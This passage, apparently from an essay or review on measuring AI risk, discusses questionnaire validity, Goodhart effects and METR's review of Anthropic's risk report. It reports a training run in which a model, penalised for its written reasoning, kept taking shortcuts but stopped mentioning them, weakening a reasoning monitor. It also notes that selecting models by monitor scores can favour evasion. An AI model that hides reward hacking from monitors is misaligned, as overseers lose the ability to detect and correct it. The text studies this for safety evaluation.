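Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young allow two uses for questionnaires. A well-designed one may be a valid test of a narrow risk in chat, where the model's answer is also its behaviour. It might also work for agents if researchers demonstrate its construct validity. For example, they could put model organisms with a known dangerous tendency in varied scaffolds and situations, and check whether the questionnaire identifies them often enough. They should also include harmless models, because a questionnaire that flagged every model would otherwise pass. They would also need to confirm that the model organisms have the tendency, which is often difficult.

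### Training on the measure

Even a well-validated measure can stop working if developers train a model to score well on it. If the model can raise its score either by behaving better or by hiding bad behaviour, training on the score rewards both. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure becomes less reliable once people make it a target.

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Google, October 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model openly discussed dropped by 61%, which would have looked like a large improvement to a developer who counted only those. But the share of shortcuts that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. The sensitivity of a monitor that could catch only mentioned shortcuts would have fallen from about 89% to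 64%.

Before the penalty, taking a shortcut usually led the model to write about it, so the writing was a fairly good sign of the behaviour. The penalty weakened that link. On Borsboom's causal account, validity depends on such a link, so training can change a test's validity without changing the test. Evidence that a monitor worked on an earlier version of a model is therefore not enough to show that it works on the current one. Google cites the episode as an example of why it does not penalise what models write in their reasoning. The developer in that episode was not the only one to put pressure on written reasoning. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on Anthropic's August 2026 report, thezvi writes that Anthropic exposed its models' reasoning to grading pressure "quite a lot".

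Developers can avoid part of the problem by keeping some tests out of training, but they can still bias the results by using those tests to choose between models. If a developer trains 20 versions of a model and releases the one that a monitor flags least, that version may be the safest or the best at avoiding the monitor. As with cutoffs that researchers tune on their own test cases, a fair estimate requires a test that the developer didn't use to choose the model.

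### Agreeing with a conclusion but not its evidence

In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic claimed that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published a review of that claim in October, *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right. But it called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk.

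These judgments are consistent because METR had a different reason for its conclusion. It thought the risk was low mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. Suppose a reviewer is already 95% sure, from what the models can do, that the risk is low. If the developer's methods would give a result of "low" 95% of the time when the risk is low and 80% of the time when it is not, that result raises the reviewer's confidence only to 96%, so the reviewer agrees with the developer but has learned very little from the result.

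A safety claim that depends on a model's limited capabilities weakens as models improve, even if nothing goes wrong. DeepMind applied its safety case, which has this limitation, only to immediate successors within four months. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues add that developers are working to give models some of the abilities that they must lack for the argument to hold. These include understanding their situation and planning, which make an agent a more useful product.

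In March, METR (2026) had reviewed an unredacted version of an earlier Anthropic report, on Claude Opus 4.6. For the October review, METR saw examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, and these led it to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Someone who read only the public report would have reached the same conclusion about the risk but trusted the monitoring too much.
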